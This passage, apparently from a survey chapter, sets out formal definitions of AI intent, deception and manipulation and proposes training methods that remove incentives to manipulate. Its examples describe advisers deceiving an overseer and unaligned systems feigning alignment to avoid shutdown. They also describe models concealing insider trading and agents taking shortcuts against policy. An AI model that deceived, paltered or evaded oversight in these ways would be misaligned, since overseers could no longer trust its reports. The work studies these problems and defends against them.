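The theorem also repairs Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, under which an agent can intend to bring about something it has no power over. Suppose that some viewers of the recommender that shows everyone addictive content fall asleep with the app running, which produces the longest watch time of all. The recommender cannot make anyone fall asleep. But it intends to affect watch time, and the sleeping viewers' watch time is the best possible outcome. So under the 2018 definition, it intends the viewing that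 happens during sleep and does not intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations cause. The newer definition reverses both results. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed some of this strangeness themselves, remarking that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the jackpot and that "intends" sounds wrong.

A second pair of theorems links intent to incentives. An agent can intend an outcome of a variable only if the diagram contains the path that an instrumental control incentive requires. If that path exists, some version of the model and some policy produce the intention. A developer therefore cannot distinguish intent from incentive using the diagram alone, but the two differ once the model is filled in. The incentive depends on whether optimal policies benefit or suffer from influencing the variable, while intent depends on why the agent followed its actual policy instead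 of another.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

Applying the definition directly requires the system's utility function and its model of the world, and neither is easy to find inside a language model. Some systems may not have a model of the world. *Model-free* reinforcement learning estimates which actions are rewarded without predicting their consequences, which seems to conflict with the requirement of foresight. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such systems can still have intent. It borrows a definition from experimental psychology, under which an agent intended a result if its attitude towards the result caused it, and treats the reward function as the source of that attitude. But the paper concedes that intending an outcome without any idea of the consequences of one's actions sounds contradictory.

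Ward and colleagues avoid the problem by offering a behavioural version. They represent a system as a *policy oracle*, a function Γ that gives the policy the system adopts under each possible intervention on its environment. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome changes its policy:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W}),

where M is the original environment and, as before, Y and W are subset-minimal. An observer can check this without knowing what the system wants.

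The behavioural and subjective versions agree under two assumptions. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it adopts a best policy under every intervention, and it must abandon the reference policy only for strictly higher utility. Suppose that fixing the outcome makes the system switch from π to π̂. Fixing the outcome at the value π gives it does not change π's utility, so if π were still strictly better than π̂, a robustly optimal system would not switch. The second assumption determines what the system does when the two policies have equal utility.

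The first demonstrations date from 2023 and 2024. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin, which is at the right-hand end of every default level. Earlier researchers had trained one agent on the default levels and another on levels where the coin's position varied. When they placed a coin directly in front of the default agent, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent had not intended to get the coin. The agent trained on varied levels did change course for a coin, so it did intend to get the coin. Checking every minimal set of outcomes was infeasible, so the result for the default agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

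They also tried the test on GPT-4, then a leading language model, by adding sentences to its prompts. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests its first answer was meant to get him medical help. In another conversation, the model had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple.

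The definition gives one doubtful result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed when the user already had the knowledge the translation would give him, so the definition, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, just as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. In that case, it did not intend the result. Or it may have understood from the start, and the new sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, the result may have been intentional. Under either explanation, the added sentence both fixed an outcome and named the explosive.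 Another prompt, in which the user mentioned C-4 without claiming to know how to make it, would have helped separate the two effects. The same difficulty affects any test that intervenes by adding text, because a language model responds to a sentence's wording as well as to the fact it states.

### Later attempts

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, infers intent from a policy without asking what the system's utility is. For a given state of the world and a possible goal, let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the goal under any policy in a comparison set, and let P be the probability under the system's actual policy. The *intention quotient* is

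(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

A quotient near 1 is evidence that the system was trying to reach the goal. The denominator, which Cano Córdoba calls *agency*, measures how much the system's choices could affect the outcome, and so how reliable the evidence is. After an accident, an investigator averages the quotient over the states that led up to it, giving more weight to states with high agency. If the evidence is too weak, the investigator generates similar scenarios and repeats the calculation. Cano Córdoba applies the method to simulated driving agents.

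Unlike the condition of robust optimality, this approach tolerates imperfect systems. But like Ashton's definition of direct intent, it can count a side-effect as intended. If Bob's fire is certain to destroy Alice's car and no other choice would harm it, then P = P_max = 1 and P_min = 0, so his intention quotient for destroying the car is 1, the same as for the insurance payout. This happens because the quotient measures how effectively a policy produces a result, and a side-effect can be as certain as the aim.

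Researchers have also begun to vary the environment of language-model agents that take shortcuts against a stated policy. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) audited 83 such shortcuts and found that the agent had tried the official route first in 74 of them. In 78, the agent's own text linked the shortcut to its task. Both findings suggest that the shortcuts were means to finishing the task. In a small follow-up, a reminder of the policy reduced the shortcuts to 4 out of 18, and so did an approved way to report being blocked. These changes do not guarantee the outcome that the shortcut would have achieved, so they show what the behaviour is sensitive to without fully testing what it was for. (A later section covers how tests of current models treat intent to manipulate.)

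### The two advisers and the choice of reference policy

In the plan-approval case with a trusting overseer, the adviser sees the plan's quality and has four possible policies: report truthfully, always report "good", always report "bad", or always report the opposite of the truth. The relevant settings are those in which the plan is good (probability 0.3) and those in which it is bad (0.7). To apply the definition, the table compares each adviser's actual policy with the other three, one at a time.

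| Adviser | Reference policy | Reference policy earns | What the adviser intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-payoff: truthful, earns 0.3 | Always "bad" | 0 | Approval of good plans |
| Shared-payoff | Always "good" | −0.4 | Rejection of bad plans |
| Shared-payoff | Opposite of the truth | −0.7 | Approval of good plans and rejection of bad ones |
| Approval-paid: always "good", earns 1 | Truthful | 0.3 | Approval of bad plans |
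| Approval-paid | Always "bad" | 0 | Approval of all plans |
| Approval-paid | Opposite of the truth | 0.7 | Approval of good plans |

Suppose the approval-paid adviser always says "good" and the reference policy is to report truthfully. If the overseer were certain to approve bad plans, truthful reports would earn 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, as much as always saying "good". The adviser therefore intends her approval of bad plans, but not her approval of good ones, which truthful reports would also have won. If the reference policy is instead to always say "bad", it would earn only 0.7 with guaranteed approval of bad plans and only 0.3 with guaranteed approval of good plans. It would need both guarantees to earn 1, so the adviser intends both kinds of approval.

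The shared-payoff adviser never causes the approval of a bad plan, so it never intends that result, whichever reference policy is chosen. This improves on the instrumental control incentive, which both advisers had for every plan. But when the plan is good and the reference policy is always to say "bad", both advisers intend the overseer's approval. They make the same true report to get that approval, and the definition does not refer to the reasons the overseer was given.

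Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner knew that the choice of reference set changes which effects count as intended. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both effects. Compared with another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money either way. In another example, someone rescues one man instead of two, partly to avoid ruining his own new shoes. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only the rescue. He counts as intending to protect his shoes only when the reference set includes the morally better choice of rescuing both men.

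In the shoe example, comparing an adviser with an honest one seems useful because it isolates what the adviser gained by departing from honesty. However, the shared-payoff adviser already reports truthfully, and comparing a policy with itself is not useful. Any comparison between the two advisers therefore has to use a different reference for each, or a less natural reference for both, such as always saying "bad".

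Putting several policies into the reference set does not solve the problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally and chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics. If it also contains the other programme, he would switch to that programme as long as five schools were guaranteed either way, so subset-minimality removes the clinics from what he intends.

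The same thing happens with the approval-paid adviser if their minimality condition is applied to the whole reference set. If the set contains the policies of reporting truthfully and always reporting "bad", the adviser intends only the approval of bad plans. If the set also contains the policy of reporting the opposite of the truth, the adviser again intends the approval of good plans. A policy that no sensible adviser would follow can thus change the result, which is a good reason to compare against each reference policy separately and name it each time.

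The choice of reference policy matters even more when the reference is as good as the actual policy. The recommender that shows everyone addictive content earns 1, and so does the helpful policy. With the helpful policy as the reference, the inequality holds before one fixes anything, so the only minimal set is empty and the recommender intends nothing. This is because the system had no reason to choose addictive content over what users prefer, even though its designers would object to that choice.

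Ties also weaken the behavioural test. Suppose the overseer is certain to approve bad plans, and an observer watches whether the adviser rewarded for her approval stops calling them good. The adviser now earns the same reward whether it stops or not. If it keeps saying "good" out of habit, the observer will wrongly conclude that it never intended to get her approval. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the system returns to the reference policy when the reward is the same either way, but training does not ensure this. A small penalty for false reports would break the tie. If the penalty were 0.1 per false report, always saying "good" would earn 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.93. That is still more than the 0.3 that truthful reports earn when approval depends on the report, but less than the 1 they would earn if approval were certain.

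The result also depends on which variables the model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting one man stops it before it kills five others. The agent intends the collision but not the death if the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, but intends the death if a single variable represents both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which model is right.

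In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further, arguing from similar cases that nobody can objectively measure whether a system pursues a goal, because the answer depends on the observer's formal model and how finely it describes the goal. For example, a mouse that heads for cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They add that the calculations become intractable when agents respond to one another. Ward and colleagues' definition covers a single decision by a single agent, so it does not yet apply to an overseer who adjusts to her adviser.

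Their argument is convincing against the claim that a system has one true intention regardless of how it is described. It is weaker against a comparison in which the model and reference policy are explicit. Two observers who agree on both will get the same table for the two advisers, and if they don't agree, they can see which assumption they disagree about. A developer could still choose a model in which a harmful effect looks like a side-effect.

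For example, the overseer loses 1 when she approves a bad plan. The adviser rewarded for approval does not intend that loss, since guaranteeing it without her approval would earn the adviser nothing. But the loss is certain once she approves a bad plan, so the adviser obliquely intends it under Ashton's extended definition. Relative to truthful reporting, the adviser does intend her to believe that a bad plan is good, because that belief leads her to approve it. If she were certain to believe that bad plans were good, truthful reports would earn the adviser 1, as much as its actual policy does.

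## Deception as intentionally causing a false belief

The adviser rewarded for approval shapes its report to make the overseer believe that a bad plan is good, which most people would call deception. A colleague who tries to convince her of the same thing is not deceiving her if he believes it himself. Ward and colleagues therefore start from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that one does not share. Researchers who build deceptive programs often work without such a definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games did not formally define deception.

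### From an incentive to a definition

Ward and colleagues first defined deception without referring to beliefs or intentions, in the 2022 workshop paper that introduced the shutdown game. In that game, unaligned systems help humans in order to avoid being shut down, and the human never shuts any system down. Suppose the human could see directly whether a system was aligned. The system's behaviour would no longer affect the human's choice, so its influence in the original game must come from what it signals about alignment. The human would also choose differently, shutting down every unaligned system. Under the 2022 definition, these two facts together give the system an incentive to deceive the human about its alignment. The human's expected payoff is 0 in the original game and would be 1 with direct knowledge.

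The same paper proves that honesty is best for the target whenever the signaller can affect the target's payoff only through the target's own decision. The plan-approval case meets this condition. The overseer's expected payoff is 0.3 with a truthful adviser, 0 if she knows the adviser is rewarded for approval, and −0.4 if she mistakenly trusts such an adviser.

The 2022 definition also covers cases where a system misleads people as a side-effect. In one example, a system earns reward for predicting precisely where a diamond is, and it states its prediction in coordinates that the human operator cannot understand, so the operator cannot tell whether the diamond is still in the vault. The system gains nothing from this confusion. Ward and colleagues considered this breadth useful where people need assurance against every kind of deception, but planned to separate intentional deception from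 side-effects. Later that year, *Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, 2022) moved the definition into structural causal games and grounded it in the philosophical literature.

In the 2023 version, a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

A proposition is a statement about the values of variables in the model, such as "the plan is good". Intention means nearly the same as in the previous section: S would have chosen differently if T's decision had been certain anyway. The system that predicts the diamond's location no longer counts as deceiving anyone, because it would make the same prediction whatever the operator was going to decide.

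### Belief as acceptance

Philosophers distinguish believing a statement from *accepting* it, which roughly means acting as if one knew it was true. Ward and colleagues define belief as acceptance. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. To test whether an agent believes φ, they compare the original game with one in which the agent observes whether φ is true.

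The requirement that the agent would have acted differently excludes people whose behaviour does not depend on φ. For example, an overseer who approves every plan her boss sponsors acts as though each plan were good, but she would also approve it if she knew it was bad. By this definition, she does not believe the plan is good, so nobody can deceive her about it.

Acceptance is useful because an observer can infer it from behaviour. Ward and colleagues also argue that it is the relevant notion for agents with incentives to influence each other's behaviour. For example, the adviser trained on approval is rewarded when the overseer approves, however confident she is.

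The disadvantage is that acceptance is all or nothing, so it misses changes in confidence that do not change a decision. The overseer approves when she assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to the plan being good. If a misleading report about a bad plan raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.45, she still rejects the plan, so she has not come to believe it is good. If the report raises the probability to 0.5, she approves, and the adviser may have deceived her. Suppose instead that she starts at 0.8 and would approve whatever the adviser reported. A lie that raises the probability to 0.95 does not change her decision, so it does not count as deception about the plan. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure might be more precise, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

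### The war game

Their main example is a game between a signaller, who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and a target. The signaller knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. The target sees that choice but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. The signaller gains 2 if the target does not attack, and a further 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The target gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

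In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. The target learns nothing from seeing the signaller defend, but not attacking is the right choice 90% of the time. The table compares the signaller's policy with the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak.

| Signaller's policy | Earns if strong (0.9) | Earns if weak (0.1) | Expected payoff |
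|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if the target were certain not to attack | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |

The bottom row shows that the signaller always defends with the intent of preventing an attack. If the target were certain not to attack, honesty would earn 3, more than the 2.9 from always defending. Guaranteeing that the target doesn't attack matters only when the signaller is weak, since a strong signaller who is honest defends anyway.

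The target believes that the signaller is strong. It never attacks in this equilibrium, just as it would not attack if it knew that the signaller was strong. It would attack if it knew that the signaller was weak. The signaller is weak in one game out of ten, and in those games the target's belief is false.

The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak. All three conditions therefore hold whenever the signaller is weak. Oddly, the behavioural test implies that a strong signaller doesn't believe it is strong either, but a strong signaller still doesn't count as deceptive, because the target's belief is then true.

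These tests change what one party knows without telling the other. To test the target's belief, one shows the target how strong the signaller is while the signaller's policy stays the same. To test the signaller's intent, one tells the signaller that the target will not attack. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extended the theory of these games to interventions that only some agents can see.

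For small games, a program can do the checking. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote an algorithm that takes a policy and a reference policy, goes through every setting of the game, and reports deception if all the conditions hold together in any setting. They warn that this exhaustive search might become intractable for larger problems. (A later section covers how they used the check to prevent deception in training.)

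### Noise, mistakes and indifference

Ward and colleagues show that the definition excludes two kinds of innocent misleading. In one example, a submarine's crew honestly signals the location of a minefield to another crew, but noise corrupts the message and the second crew forms a false belief. The first crew intended to influence the other submarine's course, but not to send it the wrong way, so the intention condition is not met.

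In the other example, a tennis umpire sees the ball with 99% accuracy, mistakenly believes it landed in, and calls it in. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, and the player's resulting belief is false. But the umpire would have called the ball out had they known it was out, so the umpire believes the call and does not deceive the player.

The condition that excuses this umpire works less well for someone who does not care about the truth. Suppose another umpire has taken a bribe to make players accept every ball as in. He also mistakes an out ball for one that is in, and calls it in. He is saying what he thinks, but he would have made the same call if he had known the ball was out, so by the behavioural test he does not believe it was in. Whether he deceives the player then depends on the reference policy used to test his intent, because an honest umpire with the same view of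 the ball would have made the same call.

An agent can also fail to believe something because it has no information about it. In an example from the 2022 workshop paper by Ward and colleagues, an AI system in a nuclear command chain can either give a human an intelligence report it has not read or withhold it. The system earns 1 if the human does not launch missiles and −1 if the human does. The report warns of an incoming attack with probability 0.3. Without the report, the human does not launch, so withholding it always earns 1. With the report, the human launches whenever it warns of an attack, so delivering it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

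Ward and colleagues expected a definition based on honesty to exclude this case, since the system does not know what it is withholding, but the 2023 conditions appear to include it. When the report warns of an attack, the human acts as though no attack were coming, and the system withheld the report to produce that decision. The system does not itself believe that no attack is coming, because it would withhold the report even if it knew an attack was coming, provided the human's policy stayed the same.

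Requiring the signaller to believe that φ is false could repair this, but only with a different account of what the signaller believes, such as one based on what it has observed. Under the behavioural test, the weak signaller in the war game does not believe that it is weak, since it would also defend if it were strong, so the requirement would exclude the definition's main example.

### The two advisers

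In the plan-approval case with a trusting overseer, the definition gives these results.

| Adviser | Plan | Report | Overseer believes the plan is | Adviser believes this too | Deception about the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-payoff | Good | "good" | Good (true) | Yes | No |
| Shared-payoff | Bad | "bad" | Bad (true) | Yes | No |
| Approval-paid | Good | "good" | Good (true) | No | No |
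| Approval-paid | Bad | "good" | Good (false) | No | Yes |

When the plan is bad, the adviser rewarded for approval meets every condition for deception. Compared with truthful reporting, it intends the overseer to approve the plan. She approves it but would have rejected it had she known it was bad, so she has a false belief. The adviser reports "good" whether the plan is good or bad, so it does not share her belief. When the plan is good, the adviser sends the same message for the same reward but does not deceive her, because her belief is true.

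The overseer can be deceived even if her trust is reasonable. Suppose she does not know which adviser she has, and a fraction r of advisers are approval-paid. The probability that a plan is good and reported as "good" is 0.3, and the probability that it is bad but reported as "good" is 0.7r. Approving after "good" is her best response as long as 0.7r is at most 0.3, so r can be at most 3/7, or about 43%. If r is 0.2, a plan reported as "good" is good with probability 0.3/0.44, or about 68%, and trusting these reports earns her 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 on average. She should keep trusting the reports, even though the approval-paid advisers deceive her about every bad plan.

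The definition separates the two advisers better than the incentive test did, but only for bad plans. When the approval-paid adviser truthfully reports that a plan is good, the report may still be steering, since the adviser would have said the same about a bad plan. This does not count as deception if the proposition tested is "the plan is good", because the overseer's belief is true. One could instead add a variable for the type of adviser and test the proposition "this adviser is the shared-payoff one". The overseer acts as though that were true, and she would reject every plan if she knew it was false. So with the approval-paid adviser, she has a false belief about her adviser even when the plan is good.

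Whether the adviser deceives her about its own type again depends on the reference policy. The adviser intends her to approve a good plan relative to always reporting "bad", but not relative to truthful reporting. An auditor using the definition therefore has to choose both the proposition and the reference policy before looking for deception.

### True statements that mislead

The three conditions do not require the signaller to say anything false, or to use language at all. The weak signaller in the war game deceives by defending. A literally true statement can therefore be deceptive if it leads the target to a false belief about something else. This is usually called *paltering*, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) defines as presenting literally true statements intended to mislead.

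Suppose that every plan undergoes a cost check and a safety check. Good plans pass both, bad plans fail one of them, and the adviser can report only true results. The overseer trusts the adviser to mention any failure. When a plan passes the cost check but fails the safety check, the approval-paid adviser says only that it passed the cost check. She approves. The adviser intended that decision, she falsely believes that the plan is good, and the adviser does not believe it. It has deceived her about the plan's quality, though not about the cost check. (A later section considers an overseer who expects selective reports.)

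An experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, gives some idea of how much accurate claims can mislead. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was told to argue for it. Their belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate sample, the model argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and was also told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in the theories it argued for rose by 4.55 points. Automated fact-checking classified about 91% of the theories as false.

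The instruction to be truthful thus removed roughly three-fifths of the effect. The rest was not purely paltering, since 5.9% of the model's checkable claims for the theories were still clearly false, compared with 22.8% without the instruction. It is also unclear how much of the change amounts to acceptance. Costello and colleagues found that the model's arguments for a conspiracy theory had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Someone whose rating shifts by a few points but who acts as before has not been deceived in the behavioural sense.

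Methods that detect only lies miss paltering, which misleads with true statements. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a way to detect when a language model makes a statement it believes to be false, and explicitly excludes misleading statements that are true. Such a detector could catch the adviser who calls a bad plan good, but would miss the one who mentions only the cost check.

### Effects or reasons

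Intent is difficult to establish, and some researchers have tried to define deception without it. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) draws on the study of animal signals to define deception by its causal effects. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the signaller, the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the signaller's. This definition does not attribute intentions to the system, but it still refers to what the system believes.

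This definition gives the same results as the 2023 definition for the two advisers, but the two differ in other cases. Suppose an adviser wrongly thinks a plan is bad but calls it good to win approval, and the overseer comes to believe, correctly, that it is good. Chen and colleagues would count the report as deceptive because her belief differs from the adviser's, and they state that the belief need not be false. Under the 2023 definition, the adviser has not deceived her about the plan. Chen and colleagues' version is closer to how one would judge the adviser, while the 2023 definition also depends on whether the plan is actually good.

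The two definitions also classify side effects differently. Suppose an adviser writes very short reports because of a length limit. The missing details lead the overseer to approve a plan the adviser knows is bad, and her approval happens to earn the adviser a reward. The adviser would have written the same report if her approval had been certain, so it did not intend her approval. But she was misled and the adviser benefited, so Chen and colleagues' three conditions hold.

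They add further criteria to separate deception from errors that happen to benefit the signaller. A deceptive signal should become more likely as its benefit to the signaller rises, recur in similar situations, and measurably change the receiver's beliefs and actions. A length limit would make the adviser's reports short whether or not that benefited the adviser, so the adviser would fail the first criterion. But asking whether a signal depends on its benefit to the system is close to asking why the system sent it, which the notion of intent was meant to explain.

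In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that a deceptive-looking output is not enough evidence of a deceptive mechanism. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade, although nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov argues that a system is deceitful only if it misrepresents what it knows, intending both to mislead and to achieve an objective, which may come from someone else.

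He tested such distinctions on two open-weight language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, the models answered questions about an equipment log they could see. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and a sampling step then picks one. Sometimes this step picked a false answer even though the model had given the true one a higher probability. An evaluator who saw only the output could mistake this for a preference for lying.

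In another experiment, a simulated trading system had used a confidential tip, and a manager asked whether it had received non-public information. Shkolnikov varied whether the manager already knew that it had. A denial can mislead only a manager who does not know, so the experiment closely resembles the 2022 test of whether a system's influence disappears once the target can see the truth. With payoffs held neutral, when the manager did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen.

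This is better evidence of deception than a false answer alone, because it links the answer to what the listener knows. But the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen on positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1, respectively, on negatively framed ones. An instruction to maximise returns also increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains, which fits poorly with intent to make a profit. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not represent the payoffs reliably.

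An overseer who wants to count how often a system's reports mislead her can use a definition based on effects alone, but to predict whether the system will mislead her in a new situation, she needs to know what its reports depend on. For example, if she could see the quality of plans for herself, the adviser rewarded for approval would have no reason to call bad plans good, but the adviser with the length limit would still write short reports.

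### Whether language models have beliefs

Every definition in this section that uses the signaller's belief is also difficult to apply when the signaller is a language model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, largely because it is hard to say what a model believes. They use a pragmatic standard, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict the system's behaviour. People can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because they know roughly what it wants, but a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain.

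A model's beliefs also change easily with context. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, they had great difficulty getting it to drop this identity. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its statement "I am Qwen" was false but sincere. In other tests, the model played a character, such as a secret service agent lying to the president, and returned to its usual identity as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. An evaluator who labels both kinds of statement as lies may be mistaking an honest error and role-play for deception.

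The clearest evidence that a person is lying is that they act against what they say. In conversation, a language model's only actions are its words, so if it makes two contradictory statements, there is no such evidence of which one it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as agents, for example by writing and running code, though they expect those cases to be hard to label too.

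These difficulties have two opposite effects on the condition that the signaller does not believe φ. If a prompt has convinced the adviser that a bad plan is good, the adviser is like the mistaken umpire, and an evaluator who misses this will wrongly accuse it of deception. But if the adviser has no stable belief about the plan, it meets the condition automatically, since the 2023 definition requires only that the signaller does not believe φ. An incoherent model could therefore count as a deceiver under that definition but not under the account of Smith and colleagues, who hold that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead anyone.

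More recent evidence suggests that capable models are fairly coherent, at least on some tasks. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. They then tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to prompts they had held back.

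For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and less capable models did much worse. This weakens the claim that language models have no beliefs to attribute. It also helps somewhat to distinguish what a model says from what it acts on, because stated probabilities predicted decisions. But the prompts gave the models no particular reason to hide what they believed. An adviser that conceals a plan's faults may answer every question about it consistently, and the number inferred from those answers would reflect the belief it pretends to have.

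Deception is easier to establish when the conversation contains the facts. *Telling FIBS* distinguishes falsehoods that the transcript alone can reveal from those that depend on what a model learned in training. If the adviser reads that a plan failed its safety check and then reports that it passed, the transcript is strong evidence that the adviser does not believe its report. Smith and colleagues' objection about role-play still applies, since a model may treat the facts in its prompt as part of a story. There may also be no document that settles whether a plan is good overall, which is what the overseer wants to know.

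Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that existing models trained to lie often do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so such training does not automatically produce clear examples of lying. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning, and checked that those beliefs carried over to new tasks. They then tested four lie detectors on these models and on others prompted to lie, and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

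## Training a system to ignore its influence on people

Detectors cannot yet establish what a language model believes, so some researchers have tried to remove a system's incentive to mislead people instead of trying to catch misleading behavior afterwards. This approach also tests definitions of manipulation, because a correct definition should make it possible to train a system that does not manipulate. If a system gains from changing people's opinions only because its reward depends on those opinions, a reward that ignores such changes should remove the incentive.

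Everitt and colleagues proposed a simple version for the recommender that maximises clicks. Developers train a separate model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. The recommender then earns no extra reward for hardening the user's opinion, because doing so doesn't change the frozen model's predictions. It still has an incentive to find posts the user would like. For this to work, the model must predict what the user would click on if earlier posts had not influenced them. Everitt and colleagues suggested training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own.

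### Delicate state and stability

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this idea into a general method. The paper defines *delicate state* as any part of the world that is both subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Its standard example is a person's political beliefs.

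A reward may be hard to write for several reasons. People may be unable to rank political beliefs from better to worse, or it may be unethical to build such a ranking into software. The law may forbid a system from aiming for a particular result, such as a certain market price for an asset. A system may also be able to alter whatever enforces the reward. Leaving people's beliefs out of the reward does not help, since a recommender rewarded only for clicks still gets more reward when people hold beliefs that lead them to click more.

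Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that the side-effects of ordinary behaviour are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, although one bad outcome from ordinary behaviour would disprove it.

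The overseer's belief in the plan-approval case is not stable in this sense, because it depends entirely on the report. A careless report that a bad plan is good harms her as much as a calculated one.

### The path-specific objective

A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. To score a candidate action, a developer takes three steps:

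1. Choose a default action, such as showing a typical mix of posts.
2. Estimate how the delicate state would have evolved after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues call this its natural distribution.
3. Calculate the reward as if the system had taken the candidate action but the delicate state had evolved as in step 2.

In symbols, let a be the candidate action, ā the default action, Z the delicate state, π the policy the system will follow later, and ε the setting. The score is

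U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε).

This is a nested counterfactual like the one that defines the instrumental control incentive. Z_ā is the value the delicate state would have had after the default action, and everything else responds to the candidate action a. Strictly, the objective also subtracts the utility of the default action, but that amount is the same for every candidate, so it does not change which one is best.

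Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the system no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. The scoring model has no directed path from the system's actions to Z, so no path runs from an action through Z to the utility. Ward and colleagues proved that this also rules out intent.

In the first section's example, with apolitical posts as the default, the path-specific objective gives political posts a score of 6 clicks instead of 8, because it ignores the 2 that came from hardening the user's opinion. That still beats the 5 for apolitical posts, so the system shows the political posts and the user's opinion hardens as a side-effect. If political posts would have got only 4 clicks from a moderate user, ordinary training would still choose them for their 8 clicks, but the path-specific objective would choose apolitical posts, 5 to 4. The objective therefore prevents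 influence only when the posts that cause it would lose to the alternative without the extra clicks that influence brings.

There are three ways to estimate the natural course of the delicate state.

| Method | Assumption about the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | It evolves as it would under a trusted default policy | Developers can simulate the whole system |
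| State baseline | It follows a chosen rule that depends only on its previous state | Developers know how it tends to change |
| Fixed state | It stays as it was at the start | Developers can record the starting state and expect little change |

The frozen user model is an example of the fixed-state method. In all three methods, the estimate must not depend on the system's action, even indirectly. If a developer kept updating the user model with clicks from users the recommender had already influenced, the estimate would again depend on the recommender's actions.

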